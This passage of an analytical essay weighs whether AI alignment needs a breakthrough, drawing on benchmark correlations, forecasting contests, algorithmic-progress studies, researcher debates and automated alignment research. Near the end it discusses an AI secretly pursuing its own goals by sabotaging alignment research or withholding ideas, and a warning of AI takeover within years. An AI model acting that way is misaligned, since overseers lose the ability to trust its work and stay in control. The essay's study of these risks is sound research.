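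For images, the negative figure comes from 63 adversarially trained networks, among which the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. On CIFAR-10, however, ordinary and robust accuracy have both risen since 2017, so a comparison between networks need not match the trend over time.

The calibration result follows partly from how the Brier score is defined. The score adds a term for calibration error to one that depends on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 67% scores 0.22, while one that always states 95% scores $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. Neither has any calibration error, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. The Brier score is still a good way to compare two corrections applied to the same model, but when used to compare different models, it mostly reflects their accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend comparing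 models by calibration error instead, and by that measure progress in general AI has done little for calibration.

Alignment with human preferences is the most disputed entry. Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks for it largely measure capability and that companies can raise the scores without making anything safer. Their case is reasonable, since MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.64 with capability even among models with no chat training. Some of the best of these models also scored higher than many chat models.

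A comparison among chat models can't show what chat training contributed, because all of them had it. InstructGPT's large lead over a GPT-3 model of the same size does show it, since scale can't explain the difference. Once every developer used the method, the remaining differences between models came mostly from their general ability. A completely successful safety advance would therefore not show up in this kind of analysis.

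The correlations also don't establish causation. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models tend to have had more safety training, so a high correlation could partly reflect safety work. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important.

### Newer results on capability and safety

Later studies have mostly found weak links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a public ranking of general quality. It concludes that making models smarter "does not inherently make them safer".

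The figures also depend heavily on which models a study includes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited benchmarks for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on misalignment tests in its original 21 models. In 19 newer models, the correlation was +0.07. Across all 40, it was −0.16, with an uncertainty range that included the original estimate. Comparing models from the same company gave average correlations near zero. On one older jailbreak test, half of the 22 models refused every request, which leaves little variation in scores to correlate with other measures.

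*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label often don't. The safety benchmarks may disagree because a word like "safety" covers several unrelated properties, not because they are badly made. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues start from a different complaint, that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. Both problems can exist at once in different parts of the field, and both make an average safety score hard to interpret.

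*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which is openly based on intuition rather than a study, is more optimistic. It argues that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes. This is compatible with the weak correlations if the gains come from work that developers do on each new generation of models.

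Benchmarks can show whether safety scores rise with capability, but not whether safety research needs capable models as tools or subjects. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scored papers by how much they depended on AI capabilities. Papers on evaluations had a median score of 3, and papers on theory had a median of 1. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations for their age, the median was 3, compared with 2 overall, and 7.3% depended on the most advanced models, compared with 2.7% overall. That share fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. Influential safety papers therefore depended somewhat more on AI capabilities than the rest, but very few needed the most advanced models.

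### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a forecasting contest that happened to cover both safety and capability. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published result on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025, with prizes for accuracy. One benchmark measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first results came in a year after the contest began.

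| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecasts. Results on MATH and MMLU were above the range that the forecasters had thought 90% likely, and Steinhardt said he had expected even less progress on MATH than they had. He found the contrast somewhat worrying because capabilities seemed to be advancing quickly and safety slowly.

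One year and one safety benchmark are weak evidence for that. The robustness forecast was also only about a year early, since the record passed 70.4% in 2023.

Steinhardt (2023) reported the results of the second round in *AI forecasting two years in*. Accuracy had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters again greatly underestimated MMLU, though they did better on MATH. This time Steinhardt had also registered his own predictions, and both results fell well within his expected range. He gave no new result for robustness.

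He also estimated that, of the gain of about 18 points on MATH, about 11 came from a larger model, more training data and a better balance between the two. He attributed another 8 to training the model on step-by-step solutions, and subtracted one because it had seen less mathematical text than its predecessor. If that is roughly right, more than half of the gain came from general scaling. Scaling offered no comparable gain in robust accuracy, which extra computation alone improves very little.

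The gap had widened further by 2025. The 2021 forecasters had expected a score of about 52% on MATH in June 2025, but leading models scored above 97% that year on a 500-question subset of it. The CIFAR-10 robustness record was about 74%. Some of the difference arises because the highest achievable score on the robustness test is lower.

In a separate tournament in 2022, people again underestimated capabilities. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given the outcome that occurred on MATH a 21% chance, and superforecasters (generalists with strong records) had given it 9%. The same people were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Such a formula would not have helped with MATH in 2021,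 however, because the score was 6.9% and there was hardly a trend to extend.

### Where training efficiency came from

There is a similar debate about breakthroughs and accumulation in general AI progress. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation, and an earlier estimate put the saving in language-model training at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That estimate fits a smooth exponential curve, which makes the saving look like the sum of many small improvements.

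To measure how much individual improvements contributed, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced components of a small modern transformer, the network design behind current language models, with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold saving because their effects overlapped.

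The rest seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. In these experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extended to the computation that leading models used in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth 352-fold. A second change, a better rule for dividing computation between the size of the model and the amount of training data, adds 3.7-fold. The total comes to 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to share out credit is by logarithms:

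$$\frac{\log 352 + \log 3.7}{\log 3360} \approx 0.88$$

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had attributed only about 20% to the transformer, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The 88% figure is extrapolated from experiments on LSTMs trained with fewer than $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations to models trained with about 100,000 times as many. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to this extrapolation and to the lack of experiments on data quality, since data quality, in its view, explains a good part of the gain. It adds that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which changes of this kind can't easily explain.

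Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that their experiment doesn't capture how much research on network design went into making enormous training runs possible.

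The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Patel and Han measure progress only from two years after the transformer appeared. That one large change was followed by a long stretch of improvement that came mostly from data. Progress on CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with min-max training first and then years of gains that came mostly from more and better images.

How sudden such progress looks also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network on each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows only because developers keep buying more computation.

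Changes like these are hard to recognise when they are new. A small-scale comparison of a transformer with an LSTM would have shown a useful reduction in compute, by a factor of a few, but finding out that the reduction grows with scale would have taken far more compute.

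## What the record predicts for alignment strategies that need a breakthrough

A plan that depends on a breakthrough needs someone to have the idea and others to recognise it before the systems it is meant for arrive.

### The argument for aiming at a breakthrough

The case for such a plan has three premises:

1. Present alignment methods will not carry over to systems that can outthink the people overseeing them.
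2. Aligning those systems will take an idea that differs in kind from present methods.
3. Researchers are more likely to find that idea if they look for it directly.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that research fields have a hard central problem, and that steady progress on smaller problems comes after somebody has solved it. He thinks work done before then probably won't carry over to the approach that succeeds. He considers it obvious that AI safety will go through such a shift before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). He also doesn't want to leave the shift to AI systems doing research, because they may produce work that looks fine on a quick review and fails later.

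The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, looked for mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would make decisions, but it now concentrates more on persuading people to pause AI development. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano heads, has taken a different theoretical approach. In an earlier interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano*), he discussed a new proof system that might solve alignment by explaining a model's behaviour.

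Other people expect many small reductions in risk to add up. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, spends most of his time on measures that AI companies could adopt on a low safety budget, and on how to get them to raise that budget. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt has argued with Wentworth about whether a central problem always exists. Greenblatt says that in medicine, computer chess and much of machine learning, most work improves one component at a time, and the gains combine.

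Wentworth answers that those fields have already solved their central problem. Greenblatt replies that many people in deep learning didn't notice when their field had solved its own, so alignment researchers could also have solved theirs without noticing. He thinks careful use of present methods might reduce the risk of handing control to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%. That is still very high, but Wentworth finds even this reduction hard to imagine.

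### The exchange under Google DeepMind's post

The two sides argued most directly in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on full reverse-engineering. The team had anticipated the charge that it was choosing quick wins over breakthroughs, and agreed that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and that part of the field should pursue it. But it expected too many researchers to choose exploratory work because they enjoy it. It advised them to set a time limit on exploring and then look for a measurable task on which their insights help.

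Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He asked readers to imagine them considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Ngo also complained that most of the field seemed to have given up on solving alignment, and quoted Shlegeris's description of his own work.

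Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that some people believe small steps can reduce the risk substantially. In his view, the vast majority of the world's progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks such steps could be enough should lean towards them. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team there, agreed. He didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought major reductions in risk were possible. A paradigm shift might reduce risk further, or the search for one might waste a lot of time.

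Ngo then conceded that he had conflated two complaints. The first was that some safety researchers no longer try to make models more aligned and mainly hope to influence politics. The second was that others do try, but as engineers, without a deeper theory of why their methods work. He wanted more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a solution would hold. Shah listed several engineering methods, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, that he thought could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that they would.

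Ngo and Shah disagreed more about whether engineering helps than about the danger. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% and didn't think survival required a complete theory of intelligence. But he thought engineering reduces risk only if people get lucky, and can easily do harm. The only work he felt sure was good was, roughly, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. Shah accepted that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but expected the work to help substantially on average.

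Shah also found Ngo's positions hard to combine. Suppose the chance of success, $p$, follows a logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ stands for everything that makes success likelier. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0.25, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01, so the same small improvement in $x$ helps about 25 times as much in the middle of the curve. Someone who thinks success is nearly hopeless has a reason to prefer long shots. Someone who thinks the chances are about even should expect many ordinary measures to help.

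The argument fails if people can't tell which measures are improvements. Shah mentioned this possibility and thought few people believed it, but Ngo says something close to it about much of the field.

### The premises against past cases

None of the seven cases involved a system that could outthink its overseers, so they don't show whether present methods would fail on one. But they include many smaller failures of the same kind. Defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, reward models failed on answers unlike their training data, and temperature scaling worked less well on blurred images. Learning from human comparisons also depends on people recognising a good answer, which gets harder as answers go beyond what they understand.

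Some researchers now think alignment doesn't need a breakthrough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that AI companies can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from their training text, which researchers did not expect in the 2010s. But Jan Leike of Anthropic says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once they are. Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on failures remaining recoverable, which nobody has tested.

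The claim that alignment needs a fundamentally new idea has mixed support. Scaling existing methods has run into limits. Robust image classifiers would need nearly a billion times as much computation to match people, and the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders levels off well above zero. But companies raised the time experts need to jailbreak a model from minutes to hours, mostly by adding layers of familiar components. A problem can become much more manageable without a new idea, although an attacker who needs only one success may still get through.

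The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes new ideas that make testable predictions, as Einstein's theory of relativity did, from those that people can only evaluate by thinking and arguing. He suspects that reaching a safe superintelligence requires some progress of the second kind, which is harder to check, but is cautiously optimistic that building trustworthy AI alignment researchers does not. The major jumps in the four fields were all testable. Other researchers could attack Mądry's networks, ask people whether they preferred InstructGPT's answers, and check the features of a toy model against known ones. If alignment needs an idea that nobody can test until it is too late, these cases are a poor guide to how often such ideas arrive.

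The teams behind these breakthroughs mostly set out to overcome a specific obstacle. Mądry and colleagues asked what a robust network should guarantee. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train programs on goals that nobody could write as a formula, and Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. They weren't just trying to raise a score or following curiosity wherever it led, and each team could find out within a project whether its idea worked.

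The record supports aiming at hard problems more than aiming at a theory of intelligence. It is weak evidence either way, because nobody has counted the teams that aimed at a breakthrough and failed. The cases also come from areas of machine learning where researchers can run experiments, so they leave out most of the theoretical work by MIRI and the Alignment Research Center.

### From a count to a forecast

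A count of past jumps gives a rough forecast if jumps arrive at random and at a steady rate. Suppose a group of fields produced $k$ jumps in $N$ field-years, where one field-year is one field studied for one year. A single field should then produce $kT/N$ jumps on average in $T$ years, and the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - e^{-kT/N}$$

With $N = 45$ and $T = 3$, two past jumps would give 12%, five would give 28% and twelve would give 55%, so the result depends heavily on how a jump is defined.

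To find $N$ for the four safety fields, one can date research on adversarial examples from 2013, on interpreting neurons in image classifiers from 2014, on uncertainty in deep ensembles from 2016, and on reward learning with deep networks from 2017. Up to 2026, that makes 13, 12, 10 and 9 years, for a total of 44, rounded to 45. The counts in the table come from the comparison of the cases.

| What counts as a jump | Jumps | Chance in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
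|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made something new possible, and the whole gain lasted | 3 | 6% | 18% | 49% |
| Made something new possible, and the gain at least partly lasted | 4 | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Any reframing or combination that changed what people could do | 8 | 16% | 41% | 83% |

The record contains no macroinventions, which Mokyr defines as radical ideas without clear forerunners. But 45 field-years is too short a period to rule out a fairly high rate of them, so a forecast of zero would be too pessimistic. If macroinventions came once every 15 field-years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in the record. At that rate, a field would have an 18% chance of producing one within three years.

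These figures are for one field. The chance of a jump in at least one of the four fields within three years is much higher, about 66% with a count of four. But a plan usually needs an idea about a particular problem. For example, a better way to calibrate image classifiers won't help someone who needs to detect deception.

### The right idea, in time

Most jumps don't solve the problem a plan needs solved. Of the four jumps in the middle row, only learning from human comparisons largely solved the problem it was aimed at. After seven more years of work on min-max training, models trained that way still misclassified a quarter of attacked images. Smoothing gives guarantees too small for many purposes, and sparse autoencoders don't reliably recover a model's own features. At a rate of one success in 45 field-years, the chance of a success in a given field within three years is about 6%.

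People also need time to put an idea to use. If that takes a year, the idea has to arrive within the first two years of a three-year period, and the chance falls to 4%. If it takes two years, as it did in several of the past cases, the chance is 2%. The delay matters much less over a ten-year period, for which the chances are 18% and 16%.

The middle row already excludes advances that failed completely, so there is no need to reduce the estimate again for later failure. But when an advance is announced, nobody knows yet whether it belongs in the count. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image defences and seven of them failed, so a company that had relied on one at random would probably have chosen badly. A plan with a short deadline has to leave time for attackers and sceptics to test the idea, or accept a high chance of trusting the wrong one.

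With more generous assumptions (eight jumps, half of which would be good enough, and one year for adoption), the estimate rises to 16% over three years. The 2% to 16% range depends heavily on judgement, but even at the high end, a plan that needs a specific breakthrough within three years has much worse than even odds.

### Whether the old rate still applies

The 23% in the table is based on only four events. Even if the steady-rate assumption and the count are both right, the usual 90% range for the true rate gives anything from 9% to 46%. The estimate also depends on the date chosen as the start of each field. Two of the four start dates are close to a candidate jump, which raises the apparent rate. Starting reward learning with TAMER in 2009 and calibration with Platt scaling in 1999 would give 69 field-years and lower the 23% to 16%.

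The choice of fields probably raises the rate as well. Fields where researchers worked for a decade without a jump, or without measurable results, are less likely to be included here. Aligning superintelligence may resemble those fields more than the ones included.

However, far more people now work on AI safety than when most of these ideas appeared. If the number of jumps grew in proportion to the number of researchers, the old rate would be much too low. There is little sign of this so far, because none of the four jumps has come since the end of 2023. That gap isn't surprising by itself, since if the four had fallen at random over the 44 field-years, there would be about a 28% chance that none fell in the last 12. But it fits Mokyr's view that radical ideas respond only weakly to incentives. Natural language autoencoders might still come to count as a jump, which would weaken this evidence.

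The largest reason to doubt the old rate is that AI systems have begun to do research.

### AI that does alignment research

Carlsmith thinks automating alignment research is a better goal than having people work out how to align superintelligence by themselves. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI companies may soon use AI to speed up their own work enormously. He would first build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, then use them to help align superintelligence. Building these systems should be no harder than aligning superintelligence directly, since an aligned superintelligence would already be one.

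How well automated research works depends on how people check the results. When progress is a single number, such as how often a model cheats, developers can train directly on it. Most experimental science is harder to judge because people must interpret the results, but they can make predictions and run another experiment. In philosophy and forecasts of unfamiliar dangers, people mostly have to rely on argument, and experts disagree for decades. Carlsmith expects automation to go best where experiments or formal proofs can check the work. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to judge work that is harder to check, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

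There is already an example with a single number. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise a superhuman AI. They measured the share of the performance gap that training recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's full potential} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

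Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports results on a scale from 0, where a student model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then raised this to 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The agents shared a forum and a program that scored their attempts.

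The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the result did not carry over to a production model. The agents had worked with models of 4 billion and half a billion parameters. They improved the score they could see, which turned out to be a poor guide to results on a larger system. Human researchers have made the same mistake many times, for example with image defences. But agents that can try hundreds of ideas in a week will find the flaws in a measure faster than people do.

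Choosing what to try is the next step up from carrying it out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results when somebody else has chosen the problem. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test decides what to do and a fixed coding agent does it, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The human baseline for each task is the best attempt among 24 experts. A model that reaches that score with half the experimental computation counts as twice as efficient.

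Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at roughly a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably ahead, but it isn't clear how far ahead. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Progress measured by final scores hasn't sped up, however, and still doubles about every 15 months. The two measures may differ because scores rise slowly near the end of a run, so a small gain in the final score can save a lot of computation.

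People working with AI are also getting faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers used one of two Claude models to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a small pilot with an easily measured goal. It compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one adds over working without AI.

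If AI makes all of research $s$ times as fast, a year yields as many ideas as $s$ years did before. At the estimated rate of one sufficient idea in 45 field-years, with a year set aside for adoption, a 1.8-fold speed-up raises the chance of finding and adopting such an idea within three years from 4% to 8%. A tenfold speed-up raises it to 36%, which would make betting on a breakthrough far more reasonable.

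The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments and half deciding which problem matters and what would count as a solution. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the decisions, the work takes 55% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI can also help with those decisions, which are hard to check.

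### Proofs, and judgements without a checker

Mathematics shows what AI can do when its work can be checked reliably. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve a certain logic problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that it came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it ten days earlier with no human input.

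On the same day, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). Like the safety advances, the proof built on earlier human work, and the experts objected that OpenAI had not properly credited that work.

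These results are strong evidence that a forecast based on human researchers can be far too low. AI found ideas that experts had missed for years, several of them within months. The results also show that AI can produce new ideas, not just tune existing methods.

Some of this ability should help with alignment. A theory group that can state its goal as a theorem could use AI to prove it and Lean to check the proof. The Alignment Research Center's work on explaining models through a new proof system looks well suited to this, and so do certified defences such as randomised smoothing. But a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, not that the definitions describe what people mean by an honest or obedient AI, so a valid proof about the wrong definition would give no protection. Of the four past jumps, only smoothing gained acceptance mainly through a theorem.

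AI is much less impressive on tasks where people have to judge the results without a checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs with a clear, high-confidence difference in score. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60%. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

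The experts found it hard too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. A funder who asks experts which long shot to back should therefore expect conflicting advice. Because models are scored only on agreement with experts, a model would lose points for recognising a brilliant but unpopular proposal.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, they write that they are unsure how well good judgement on checkable problems will carry over to safety problems that are hard to check. If it carries over well, the mathematics results and TasteVal are early signs of what AI will soon do for alignment.

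Other evidence suggests that models' ability to choose research questions lags behind their ability to study them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, have started to measure reasoning in areas such as philosophy and AI forecasting, which lack practical feedback. Developers can at least use such tests to see whether models are improving at this kind of work, though training models hard on the tests risks producing arguments that merely please the graders.

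An AI that secretly pursues its own goals might also sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas, a danger with no parallel in the human record. Carlsmith thinks current models are unlikely to be doing this. If later ones do, people could still use experimental work they can check thoroughly, but untestable arguments from such a system would be worth very little. He also lists more ordinary ways to fail, such as too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or too little time and computing power to use the automated researchers once they exist.

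### The time available

In November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent learning from human feedback, but Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Geoffrey Hinton described it as a temporary fix, because it trains a model to score well without ensuring that the model's goal is to help.

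Christiano used to expect powerful AI to take much longer. In the earlier podcast interview, he gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that progress would be fairly gradual and that people would make it safe. By November, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down, and put the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%.

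His estimate can be set beside the rate of breakthroughs. If a needed idea arrives at a steady rate $a$ and superintelligence at a steady rate $h$, the chance that the idea comes first is

$$\frac{a}{a+h}$$

A one-in-three chance within a year corresponds to $h = 0.41$. One sufficient idea in 45 field-years corresponds to $a = 0.022$, and the idea then comes before superintelligence about 5% of the time. If AI made the search ten times as fast without bringing superintelligence any closer, this would rise to 35%, but the same AI would probably speed up both. The calculation also assumes that one person's forecast for a single year applies to every later year. If progress slowed after that year, the idea would have a higher chance of coming first.

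Christiano doesn't expect people to find the whole solution in time either. He thinks better graders and fewer exploitable rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope, as Patel summarises it, is that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. This plan depends on AI making the breakthrough instead of human researchers, and on people being able to tell a real solution from one that is convincing but wrong.

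Extra time would help only if it is substantial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At the past rate of four jumps in 45 field-years, six extra weeks would add about one percentage point to the chance of a jump in a given field. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days at the median, which would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

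A six-week delay makes almost no difference to the chance that researchers find a sufficient new idea, whereas extending the time available from three years to ten raises that chance from 4% to 18%, even without faster research. The delay could still be useful, because Anthropic's staff may use it to fix known weaknesses, and a company that has paused once may find it easier to pause for longer.

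### Dividing the effort

The low forecast doesn't by itself show that money should go to incremental work. That decision depends more on whether present methods will work on a superintelligence than on how often breakthroughs come. Suppose a breakthrough has a 4% chance of arriving in time and would remove all the risk from misaligned AI. It then removes 4% of the risk on average, and incremental work is the better choice if it removes more than that. But if present methods will all fail against a superintelligence, incremental work may remove almost none of the risk, and even a 4% chance of a breakthrough is worth pursuing.

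How much several imperfect methods help together depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If three methods each have a 40% chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 78%. If all three depend on the overseer being able to spot a bad answer, they may fail together, and the chance stays close to 40%. Shah and Nanda's case for adding up small reductions in risk is strong when the methods fail independently. A funder can therefore favor a method that fails for different reasons over a slightly better version of one already in use.

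Someone who accepts all three premises should spread money over many independent attempts, since experts agree so little about which proposals are good. Theoretical work whose results a proof checker can confirm deserves a larger share than before 2026, because AI can now do much of it. Gaining time is also very valuable under these premises, and delays of years matter far more than delays of weeks. Incremental research is still useful, mainly for making automated researchers reliable enough to use and for testing their ideas quickly.

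A funder who thinks small reductions in risk add up should put most of the money into monitoring, layered safeguards and better training data, and pay outsiders to attack the results. It still makes sense to spend a smaller share on long shots. The toy model of superposition and the first experiments with human comparisons cost very little compared with training a leading model, and both changed what later researchers could work on. Google DeepMind's advice to set a time limit would have suited these projects, which produced testable results early. It would be much less suitable for a search for a new theory of intelligence, so a funder who wants one has to commit for years and accept that there may be nothing to measure along the way.

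Wentworth and Greenblatt's disagreement also suggests experiments whose results could shift funding between the approaches they favour. Researchers could build overseers much weaker than the models they supervise, then see which methods still work as the gap widens. The weak-to-strong experiment was an early version of this, and its failure on a production model is weak evidence for Wentworth's view. If several unrelated methods kept working across a wide gap and on production models, funders would have much less reason to bet on a breakthrough.
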